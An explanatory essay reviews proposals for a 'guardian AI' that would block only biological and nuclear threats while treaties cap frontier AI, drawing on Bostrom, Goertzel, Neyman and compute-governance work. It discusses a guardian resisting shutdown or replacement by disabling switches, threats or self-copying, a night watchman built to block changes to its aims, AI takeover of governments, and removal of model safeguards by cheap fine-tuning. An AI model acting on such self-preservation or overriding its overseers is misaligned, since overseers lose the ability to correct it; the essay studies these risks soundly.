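# Dividing Protection Between Treaties on Frontier AI and an AI That Blocks Only Biological and Nuclear Threats

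## What the split proposes, and where it comes from

The split is a proposal to divide the work of preventing technological catastrophe between human governments and an AI. Governments would limit the development of the most capable AI by treaty and enforce the limit themselves. A separate AI would have standing authority only to stop biological and nuclear catastrophes. The proposal belongs to a debate, now about fifteen years old, over whether humanity needs a powerful machine to protect it from other powerful technologies, and how much authority that machine should have.

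A *guardian AI* is a highly capable AI with standing authority to prevent certain catastrophes. A *narrow mandate* allows it to act only against listed threats. A *wide mandate* also lets it prevent or supervise the building of other powerful AI. The split gives the guardian a narrow mandate that lists only biological and nuclear threats.

Suppose a terrorist group orders the DNA for an engineered virus. The guardian has authority to intervene before anyone releases it, and has the same authority when a government prepares a nuclear strike. If a company secretly trains an AI far more capable than the treaty allows, the guardian may well notice, since it has to watch much of the world to do its job, but it is not allowed to act. Inspectors have to find the company and governments have to shut it down. The division becomes awkward when an AI trained in breach of the treaty starts to design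 a pathogen. On a literal reading of the mandate, the guardian may block the pathogen but must leave the AI running.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change from year to year. *Superintelligence*, which several writers call ASI (artificial superintelligence), means AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The treaty's target is *rival AI*, which is any AI outside the guardian's control that is capable enough to cause a catastrophe or defeat the guardian. The usual candidate for inspectors to measure is *compute*, the computing work that goes into training or running an AI, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A *compute cap* is a legal limit on the compute used to train one system. Anthony Aguirre's plan in *Keep The Future Human* has no guardian. It would use compute caps to prevent superintelligence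 while a large industry of more limited "Tool AI" continues.

The split as a whole has no known author, and nobody appears to have published a defence of it. It is a reconstruction whose treaty half comes from people who want to cap AI, and whose guardian half comes from people who mostly wanted the guardian to police AI as well.

### Two remedies for a vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known statement of the underlying problem. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. No one has yet drawn a black ball, which is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".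 He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop an individual or a small group determined to do something highly illegal. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

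He considers four ways out. He sees only limited promise in changing people's motives or restricting technology, though he favours giving up a few especially dangerous lines of research. The other two are preventive policing, which would let states stop almost any individual from carrying out an act of mass destruction, and global governance, which would reliably make states cooperate when the stakes are highest.

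Whether a danger calls for policing within states or agreement between them depends on who can cause it. In one of Bostrom's thought experiments, anybody can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. An agreement between governments would not stop the one person in a million who wants to use it, so each state would have to watch its citizens closely enough to catch that person in time. In another, nuclear-armed states each have a strong incentive to strike first. Even perfect policing of citizens would not help there, because the governments themselves are the danger. An engineered pandemic can call for both remedies, because an attacker could work in any country whose government declines to police its citizens.

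Bostrom names AI, along with biological weapons and drone swarms, among the technologies that might one day give states such an incentive to strike. The split partly resembles his scheme, then, because it leaves AI to governance and biology to policing, with a machine in place of the police. But the split also assigns nuclear weapons to the machine, while Bostrom's account makes them a problem for governance. A real bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material that is hard to make, and he counts only nine states that have one. His own answer is a global institution that orders states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and then inspects, or that keeps an arsenal itself as a buffer against any *breakout*, a dash from apparent compliance to a forbidden capability. The split sorts dangers by technology and Bostrom sorts them by who can use them, so his paper cannot supply an argument for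 where the split draws the line.

The paper also doesn't contain a guardian. Even its most extreme illustration of policing, a "High-tech Panopticon", uses AI as a filter and leaves the authority with people. Everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Algorithms classify what the wearer is doing and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who decides whether to ask questions or send a patrol. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about 140 US dollars per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP in total.

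He also suggests more modest steps for biology, such as background checks in some laboratories and a small number of closely monitored firms that make DNA to order, but warns that such steps protect against only particular subsets of the possible dangers. The same warning applies to an AI that blocks only biological and nuclear threats, since neither it nor the treaties on frontier AI would cover a black ball that came from nanotechnology.

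### Guardians that police AI

The proposal to give the authority to a machine is older than Bostrom's paper. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described an AI somewhat smarter than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. The Nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything a strong majority of humans would oppose. It would have to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is somewhat arbitrary. Until then, it would keep things stable while humanity worked out how to build superintelligence well.

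The Nanny's mandate is very wide. It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and it would prevent the development of any technology that threatened its ability to achieve its other goals, most obviously a smarter AI. Goertzel responds to the worry that somebody might build one by saying that the Nanny could spot it as easily as a bright person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), his journal article of the following year, lists AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology together as the dangers that might lead people to want a Nanny.

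Goertzel's reasons are a problem for the split because they apply to AI as much as to biology. He assumes that nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology. He adds that destruction keeps getting cheaper, and that humans will find it harder and harder to monitor what others are developing. If the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, he writes, China and Russia would most likely treat the decision as an opportunity. A defender of the split has to explain why these reasons hold for biology but not for AI, so that states could hold back AI even though they couldn't hold back biology.

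A later version lowers the guardian's intelligence. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, sort the ways of making every AI on Earth safe by how many advanced AIs the world ends up with. "No AI" solutions include international bans and limits on scarce inputs such as chip factories. In "One AI" solutions the first powerful system prevents the others. They treat a Nanny as a "One AI" solution, and for them it is a system that does not improve itself. It can come at four levels:

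- a surveillance network with little intelligence of its own, which enforces a ban on self-improving systems;
- a large international AI whose strength lies in stored knowledge and data;
- a net of narrow AIs that acts as a police force;
- Goertzel's original, a form of superintelligence.

They look at the lower levels because a superintelligent guardian is as hard to control as any other superintelligence. They hope for a system that is strong enough to control dangerous research but weak enough for people to control.

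The split can use a similarly limited AI, and it may need to. A treaty that caps AI everywhere has to either exempt the guardian or require it to stay below the cap. An exemption means that somebody gets to build the kind of system the treaty forbids to everyone else. A guardian below the cap avoids that problem but is weaker than any AI built above the cap in violation of the treaty. The split cannot adopt the Nanny's role, because the Nanny's whole purpose in this scheme is to stop dangerous AI, which the split leaves to treaties.

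Turchin and colleagues were also pessimistic about both halves of the split. They thought an agency able to enforce limits on AI would need the power to use force and would amount to a world government for that one purpose. They saw little prospect of support for such an agency without a spectacular accident. They thought building a Nanny might require a united world government too. If they are right, each half still faces the political problem it would have faced alone.

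*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the twelve futures in Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, one of which, "Gatekeeper", exactly reverses the split. In it, people create a superintelligent AI whose goal is to interfere as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another superintelligence. Governments remain responsible for pathogens and warheads, the threats that the split assigns to its guardian AI. Robots slightly less intelligent than humans are common, and technological progress stalls for ever. Another of the futures, "1984", has no guardian AI, and a human-led surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research.

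### The night watchman and its variants

The nearest published relatives of the split are two short passages in a blog post. Eric Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, proposes a superintelligence with the narrow purpose of keeping world peace. The name comes from the night-watchman state of political theory, a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and keeps its monopoly on force. Neyman's version would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would warn it that the attack could not succeed, and if that failed it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would also prevent or audit rival superintelligences, because those are the biggest threat to its ability to keep the peace. That last duty makes the mandate wide, however modest the proposal sounds.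 (Neyman adds that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were thinking about a very similar idea in 2022.)

One modification he lists replaces the single night watchman with several AI systems that have separate goals. One system protects against biological threats, another prevents the deployment of unsafe AI, and another negotiates between countries to prevent war. The first does close to half the job of the split's guardian, which blocks both biological and nuclear threats. But his modification still uses an AI system to police AI, while the split leaves that to treaties.

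Another modification is a conventional treaty under which the major powers gradually build more powerful AI, with enough openness that each side can verify the other's training procedures. As in the split, people limit AI by agreement, but the treaty replaces the guardian rather than supplementing it. It also allows AI to keep getting more powerful, whereas the split's treaty could set a fixed limit.

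The split is roughly the biological system from the first variant, with nuclear weapons added to its list, plus a treaty on AI like the one in the second. The two variants were proposed for different circumstances. Neyman's main proposal supposes that people have basically worked out how to train AIs that they can trust, while he offers the treaty for worlds in which progress is fairly continuous and that trust is incomplete. The split needs enough trust to give an AI power over pathogens and nuclear arsenals, but also enough distrust, or enough caution, to keep other AI under a cap. Somebody might trust one modest and heavily tested system and still fear a race to build stronger ones, but this is a narrower set of circumstances than either variant assumes.

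Sorted by who handles which threat, the proposals fall into four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Rival AI | Biological threats | Nuclear weapons | Closest published source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide guardian | Guardian | Guardian | Guardian | Goertzel; Neyman |
| Gatekeeper | Guardian, against rival superintelligence only | States | States | Tegmark, in the summary by Conn |
| The split | States, by treaty | Guardian | Guardian | None for the whole |
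| No guardian | States, by treaty or ban | States | States | Aguirre, on compute caps |

The first three rows share the assumption that people can make the guardian follow its mandate. Neyman states this as a condition of his proposal. Goertzel argues for it, saying that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that an AI whose architecture inclines it towards certain goals has no reason to drop them. He concedes that nobody can specify those goals precisely, and as a partial remedy he would also give the Nanny the goal of listening to people who think it has misread its instructions. Turchin and colleagues report that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon doubted that this would be any easier than making a self-improving AI safe.

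A narrow mandate helps less with this than it may seem to, because a guardian that can stop a nuclear power from launching its missiles must be able to overpower that state, however few things it is allowed to do.

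## The case for leaving AI to treaties and biology and nuclear weapons to an AI

A guardian with few duties can still be powerful, so a defender of the split has to show why AI in particular should be left out of those duties. There are four arguments for leaving it out: states can observe AI development more easily than bioengineering, a guardian with no power over AI is easier to replace, states would consent to such a guardian more readily, and the treaties and the guardian are unlikely to fail together. The writers who supply the premises for these arguments were mostly defending other conclusions.

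### Visible data centres and hidden laboratories

One argument for this division is that frontier AI training is easier to detect than work on pathogens. Training a frontier AI takes a large data center, which states can find without an AI's help, while a small laboratory may be enough to make a pathogen. On this view, the protective AI should watch for the threats that human inspectors are least able to detect.

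*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can regulate AI through the chips it needs. Large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Governments can restrict access to chips much more easily than access to data or algorithms, and only a few firms control the key steps in making them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the same case and adds that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, concludes that states could probably verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort.

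The premise about biology comes from the scientist Michael Nielsen. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) writes that only the great powers could plausibly threaten humanity's existence in 1960, and that maintaining the threat took a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering has since put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. Their work is also hard to tell apart from ordinary industry. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) borrows a comparison from the arms-control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe: a missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise, but a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Daley places AI data centres between the two, because they are easy to see but the same chips may serve a chatbot, a research project and an intelligence agency.

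A watcher has to understand the work at least as well as the attacker does, which is a reason to want a capable AI as well as more inspectors. The defender can support this with Nielsen (2024), who discusses companies that make DNA to order in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*. Members of an industry consortium do roughly 80 per cent of this work, and they voluntarily screen orders for sequences similar to those in a database of regulated pathogens, but Nielsen says that this screening is easy to evade. He compares the general problem to that of a nineteenth-century officer visiting the Manhattan Project, who would realise from its scale and secrecy that something important was going on but wouldn't know why anyone wanted to put uranium in a centrifuge. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, already discusses AI for monitoring laboratory activity, but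 an AI that monitors has much less power than one with authority to intervene.

This argument supports assigning biology to the guardian, but not nuclear weapons. Missile silos are the easy case in Vaynman and Volpe's comparison, and Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, describes states as having successfully managed the difficulties of checking nuclear agreements. If treaties should handle visible threats, they should handle nuclear weapons too. A defender of the guardian can answer that inspectors can count warheads but can't stop a launch in the minutes after an order to fire. That argument depends on speed, however, and would need its own evidence.

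Visibility may also be temporary. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a system needs 100,000 chips to train today and the slowest rate continued, ten chips of the same kind could train an equally capable system in the same time after a little over eight years. At the fastest rate, it would take a little over two years to reach that point. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research that ran large-scale training with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, and warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade. Even now, only training requires the large plant. Barnett notes that a finished model can run on a few chips.

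Supporters reply that a treaty can slow this erosion by limiting research as well as chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines limits on training, which inspectors would check by tracking chips, with a ban on research that would make those limits impossible to verify. Barnett adds that few people can currently advance the frontier, so a government would find it hard to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. That advantage lasts only while people do the research, and he expects restrictions on researchers to be far less effective once AI can do it. The argument from visibility therefore holds for some years, and for longer only if the treaty restrains the research that would make AI development easy to hide.

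### A guardian that people can replace

Any first guardian is likely to have faults that people discover only once it is in use. Nielsen argues that a civilisation must repeatedly solve the problem of supplying enough safety as its technology changes. If he is right, a guardian designed for today's threats will need revision and eventually replacement.

A wide guardian makes that difficult. In Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, the night watchman blocks attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure its creators agree on in advance. Neyman thinks this procedure should be hard to use and require a consensus of the major powers. He also considers letting the night watchman settle unclear points in its own rules, for example by simulating what a panel of people would decide. The night watchman keeps improving itself so that no other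 AI catches up. If the major powers deadlock, or the night watchman misreads the procedure, nobody can build an AI strong enough to correct it, because the night watchman would block that AI as a rival.

One commenter under Neyman's post raises a related worry about bargaining. The terms on which countries leave the arrangement depend on what happens if they can't agree. Today countries can go to war as a last resort, but the night watchman would prevent that. Unless someone designs another last resort, the night watchman stays in place if negotiations fail, so any power that benefits from it can refuse to agree.

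Under the split, the guardian has no authority over other AI. Its makers can build a successor, run both systems side by side and then retire the old one. The treaty may well forbid the successor, since anything better than the guardian could exceed the compute cap. The makers would then need an exemption from governments, which may be slow or stubborn but don't need the guardian's permission to grant one.

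That assumes the guardian would let itself be replaced. *The shutdown problem* lists what a capable artificial agent could do to avoid being switched off: disable the switch, make promises or threats, copy itself to new servers, or block access to its power supply. Many different goals would give it a reason to try. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why using the example of an AI that wants only to fill the world with titanium cubes. The AI resists being given a new goal only because an AI with a different goal would make fewer cubes. A guardian whose goal is to prevent plagues would have the same kind of reason to resist a successor if it expected that successor to be slightly more lenient about risky experiments. Taking AI off the guardian's mandate removes its permission to block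 the successor but doesn't change its reason to do so.

Designers usually hope to make the guardian *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown even when resisting would serve its goal. But if they can do that reliably, a wide guardian would accept shutdown too, and the split loses its advantage. If they can't, the narrow guardian may also resist. The split helps most in the intermediate case, where the guardian follows its written rules faithfully but the rules turn out to be bad, because a wide guardian would then prevent anyone from building a better one.

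A defender of this division can also propose a guardian AI with little power. An AI that only screens DNA orders and alerts the police would have little means of resisting, and people could switch it off whatever its goals. That might not be true of an AI that can stop a nuclear launch against the wishes of the state that ordered it.

### What states might accept

A guardian built in secret by one country would look to the others like a weapon, so the major powers have to agree to it. Neyman proposes that they first sign a compromise that spells out the guardian's duties. The builders would then let them inspect the work closely enough to see that the AI follows the agreed text and has no hidden backdoor. He admits this may be too much to expect, but thinks something about half as good is realistic. His precedent is the United States Constitution, whose framers compromised over the slave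 trade and how to represent the states because almost any union seemed better to them than none.

Neyman identifies the ban on competing superintelligences as a possible "sticking point", because countries may want powerful AI of their own. He proposes that the night watchman keep improving so that it can safely allow stronger and stronger systems, but countries would still need its permission. The argument from consent is that governments would more readily accept an AI that did not enforce this ban. A government that would never let a machine decide who may build AI might still let one stop plagues, since most governments would seem to lose little by it.

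The sceptical comments under the post partly support this. One commenter doubts that any major nation would give up the right to invade as a last resort, and objects that Neyman has added duties, such as policing claims to space, that would make the agreement fail. Another, who had independently proposed a "Guardian AI", thinks that preventing self-replicating weapons is probably possible but that general peacekeeping is much harder. Both comments favour a short list of duties. But the second commenter's list includes powerful AI, which the split leaves to treaties, along with self-replicating weapons, and it omits nuclear weapons, which the split gives to the AI.

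A third commenter suggests how to make an AI that watches for biological weapons acceptable. An investigation force that enforced only a ban on self-replicating weapons could search far more widely than the police do, provided it leaked nothing about anything else. Human investigators can't forget what they have seen, but an AI investigator's operators could wipe its memory of everything except the official report. Someone replies that nobody would believe a promise to keep everything else secret, and that even if it were kept at first, governments would be tempted to use the searches for other purposes.

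The history of arms control gives the sceptics better evidence. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international verification. According to Daley, negotiations to create one failed in part over commercial secrets, biodefence research, and export controls. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. So governments have accepted inspectors for nuclear weapons, which the split would hand to an AI, but rejected them for biology, where the split depends most on access. Nuclear powers would probably also resist any AI that could disable their deterrent.

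A defender can reply that a machine need not see as much as a human inspector. Nielsen describes a scheme for checking DNA orders in encrypted form, so that a central screening service never learns what the customer is making. The SecureDNA collaboration has built a prototype that includes some of these ideas. The Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests using AI to find patterns in convention members' declarations and in data such as trade flows, which could support less contentious early discussions. But Daley, writing about AI compute, calls it conjecture that monitoring could separate evidence of compliance from a hostile state's other secrets. He also warns that better analysis makes better spying possible. An AI that can recognise a new pathogen from indirect evidence could probably work out a company's trade secrets from the same evidence.

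The split also does not spare states the concession that Neyman worries about, since they still have to limit their own AI. But they promise this to one another instead of submitting to a machine. Many governments would find that easier, because they could later renegotiate the treaty or leave it, though this freedom also makes the treaty less reliable as protection.

### Protections that fail separately

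Engineers avoid designs in which one broken part brings down the whole system. Nielsen applies this principle to surveillance, calling reliance on a trusted governing authority "a single point of failure". Neyman suggests dividing the night watchman into systems that check each other: one decides what to do, another confirms that the decision is within its powers, and another acts. Leaving frontier AI to treaties would divide protection further by giving part of it to people.

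Dividing protection between a treaty and an AI guardian can reduce the chance of losing all of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the guardian has a 10 per cent chance of failing badly over some period. If it guards against everything, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing all protection. If a treaty covers AI instead, and it also has a 10 per cent chance of failing, independently of the guardian, the chance of losing both is 1 per cent, although the chance of losing at least one rises to 19 per cent. In general, the chance of losing both is the chance that the treaty fails multiplied by the chance that the guardian fails given that the treaty has failed. If that second chance is 50 per cent, the chance of losing both is 5 per cent.

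Some failures would indeed stay separate. The guardian might overlook an unfamiliar pathogen, or shut down a harmless vaccine laboratory, without weakening the treaty. Inspectors might miss a small illegal training run that produces nothing dangerous, and the guardian would carry on as before. Several of the worst failures would not stay separate:

- **A rival AI escapes the treaty.** It may be able to defeat the guardian, or design pathogens faster than the guardian can recognise them. Barnett argues that nobody can currently prove to other states that every copy of a trained model is gone, so governments couldn't be sure of undoing the failure.
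- **The great powers go to war.** Barnett expects a war between the United States and China to end even basic diplomacy over AI, and to increase the pressure to build stronger systems. Each side would also have its strongest reason to disable a guardian that stood between it and its nuclear weapons.
- **Someone steals the guardian.** If it has an exemption from the compute cap, the thief acquires exactly the kind of AI that the treaty forbids, together with a copy of the guardian on which to practise attacks.
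- **The guardian turns on the governments it serves.** If it can overpower a nuclear state, it can also overrule that state's AI inspectors.

Theft by an insider has a precedent in biology. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American media and political offices, killing five people. The FBI later said it believed the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher and anthrax expert who had helped investigate the attacks. Nielsen uses the case to show that a defence programme can create the materials and expertise for an attack.

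A defender can accept all this and still say that partial independence is better than none. Governments could run the guardian on separate hardware with separate staff and refuse to let the treaty's inspectors depend on its data, although this would waste much of the data it collects. The guardian could also protect the world from pathogens while diplomats repaired a damaged treaty. That would help most with the problems that Barnett rates as reversible, such as states refusing inspection or leaders being unwilling to enforce the rules. But he lists fifteen ways governments could lose control of AI development. One is the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, and he thinks eight of the others, including refusing inspection, could directly cause it. Diplomats may therefore run out of time to repair the treaty without warning, even with a guardian in place.

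### What the case needs to be true

The split can work only if frontier training stays visible for as long as the guardian operates, or if governments replace the arrangement before training becomes easy to hide. Inspectors have to find violations before anyone finishes training an AI that can defeat the guardian. Governments that refused inspectors in their biological laboratories have to accept the guardian there, and also limit their own AI. The guardian has to be capable enough to recognise a pathogen that nobody has seen before, but people still have to be able to switch it off.

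Those last two requirements may be compatible for a guardian that deals only with biology, because recognising a pathogen takes understanding more than force. They are much harder to reconcile if the guardian must deal with nuclear weapons too. Including nuclear weapons also weakens the arguments from visibility and consent, since states can already inspect one another's arsenals and have agreed to do so. The case for the split is therefore strongest when the guardian blocks only biological threats, and adding nuclear weapons would require a separate argument that treaties can't prevent their use.

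## The case that the guardian must police rival AI too

Someone can agree that a guardian AI would be most useful against pathogens and still think it is a mistake to leave rival AI to treaties. On this view, a guardian that ignores other AI can't protect anyone for long, because eventually somebody will build an AI that defeats it or helps attackers get past it. Eric Neyman gives the fullest published version of this argument in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*.

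### What the night watchman would do

Neyman imagines the United States and China racing to build superintelligence. Humans still make most of the important decisions, but people expect superintelligence to arrive within a year or two. If many people have access to powerful AI, small groups could commit major acts of bioterrorism. If only a few actors control it, those that fall behind might start a nuclear war to stop an enemy from gaining a decisive advantage. The night watchman could be the centrepiece of a treaty between the two countries that averts the race.

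It would have seven duties:

- prevent invasions, genocide and bioterrorism, while leaving ordinary crime to national governments;
- watch the world closely enough to do this, with as little intrusion as possible;
- prevent or audit the training of competing superintelligences;
- stop anyone from shutting it down or changing its aims outside the agreed procedure;
- block premature claims to space, such as one country buying a large part of the galaxy before anyone understands its value;
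- prevent other irreversible seizures of the future, such as an authoritarian government that AI keeps in power;
- stop extortion and similar tactics in negotiations between countries.

The major powers would agree on these duties before verifying the AI's training. Neyman expects AI to help the negotiators find compromises, some of them unpleasant. Ideally, he would have the night watchman stop a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but he would accept an explicit exception if China refused to sign without one. If the United States and China couldn't trust a shared system, each could build its own. The Chinese night watchman would oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one would oversee everyone else. Neyman leaves open what would happen if the two systems disagreed.

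The night watchman's other duties depend on its duty to police rival superintelligences, which Neyman sees as the biggest threat to its work. He expects peacekeeping to be fairly easy for it because it would be by far the most capable AI in the world and would make sure it stayed that way. Without power over rival AI, Neyman's main reason for expecting the night watchman to succeed would no longer hold.

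### From blocking attacks to policing AI

Neyman wasn't writing against the split, but his claim can be turned into an argument against it:

1. A sufficiently capable AI could give people the means for a biological or nuclear attack, or could disable the guardian.
2. The guardian can't reliably prevent such attacks unless someone stops people from building or using that kind of AI.
3. Human institutions won't reliably stop them.
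4. The guardian therefore needs the authority to do it.

Someone could accept the three premises and still oppose widening the mandate if they thought a guardian with power over AI was more dangerous than the attacks it would prevent. One commenter on Neyman's post takes roughly this position, calling a global body with a monopoly on violence "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism". The commenter would rather speed up the development of defensive technologies.

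Nielsen (2025) supports the claim that AI can supply the means of attack. In *ASI existential risk*, he imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a lethal airborne virus and help release it. A well-designed system would refuse, but Nielsen thinks this gives limited protection, because armed forces, open-source groups and others will want systems without such restrictions. People can also remove the restrictions. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic agent. Nielsen thinks the danger comes from the power that AI gives people, whether or not any single system obeys its makers. If he is right, a guardian that acted only against disobedient AI would not stop an AI that obeys a terrorist.

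The claim is weaker for nuclear weapons. Nielsen reports that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, believed a very simple bomb was possible, and that his remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material is hard to get. An AI that improved the design wouldn't remove that obstacle.

An AI could more easily cause a nuclear attack by frightening a state that had fallen behind, as in Neyman's scenario. Under the split, the guardian would block the strike but leave alone the AI that provoked it. The guardian would also remove the threat of a nuclear strike, which is one of the threats that might have deterred a government from building that AI.

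### How much AI helps with biological weapons

The best direct evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. According to the trial team's summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the virus was a relatively safe stand-in that can't replicate by itself.

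Seventy-six participants could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use.

Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells, 69 per cent against 55 per cent, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly hindered participants or more than doubled their success.

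So few participants succeeded that the result is hard to interpret. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that frontier AI could do. But the trial was easier than a real attack in that nobody had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project.

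Later work on the transcripts suggests that bad advice from the models was part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them made the right product, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

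But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Measured against those 29, the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent of all 56. The higher figure may overstate the participants' manual skill, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and think a new trial could show a larger effect.

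Researchers disagree about how much a novice's inexperience protects against misuse. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak distinguish basic techniques, which a novice can learn in days or weeks, from the ability to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years to develop. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic techniques. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale is more doubtful. He says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that making a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus.

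AI models working alone score much higher on tests than the people who use them. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, notes that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices helped by several models with unaided novices, experts, and models working alone. Hindustan Times reports that novices with AI scored 28 per cent on one virology test, while the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 per cent. Some of that gap may come from novices using older models, but novices also struggle to ask the right questions and recognise wrong answers.

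A trial of novices measures how much AI helps people who can't judge its advice, but the guardian might face a rival AI that plans the work itself or advises trained scientists. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, is more worrying. It says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning groups that already have money and expertise. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The card is a company's assessment of its own product, so it can't replace an independent trial, but it concerns the people most likely to succeed.

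Outside experts who test the models have also raised alarms. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman said one chatbot volunteered attack steps he hadn't thought to ask about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reply that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real harm. A chatbot transcript is weaker evidence than a laboratory result, and experts quoted in the same report say an attack would still require significant expertise.

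Greater success in a laboratory also wouldn't raise the danger to the public by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak with a future repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as successful.

The evidence so far makes it plausible that AI can supply the means for a biological attack, especially to people who already have skills and equipment. It also complicates the idea of policing frontier AI in particular. General models are gaining skills that only specialised tools used to have. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that GPT-6 models can design new proteins using only reasoning and code. But Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that a fairly small model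 trained on biological data can design toxins or new viruses that infect bacteria. A compute cap or a mandate to police only frontier AI would miss such small models, but a mandate that covered them would have the guardian supervising ordinary university computing.

### Three attacks under different mandates

How much a narrow mandate leaves unprotected depends on what the rival AI does. The table compares three attacks under three mandates: a narrow one, a narrow one with a limited right to repel attacks on the guardian, and a wide one.

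| What the rival AI does | Narrow mandate | Narrow mandate with a right to repel attacks | Wide mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs a pathogen for a terrorist group | The guardian may stop the group, but must leave the AI running | The same | The guardian may also shut down the AI or prevent its training |
| Falsifies data from the guardian's sensors | The guardian must wait for a biological or nuclear threat | The guardian may cut off the intrusion | The guardian may also shut down the AI or prevent its training |
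| Takes over a government through bribery and propaganda | The guardian may not act | The guardian may not act unless the AI attacks it | The guardian may prevent the AI's training |

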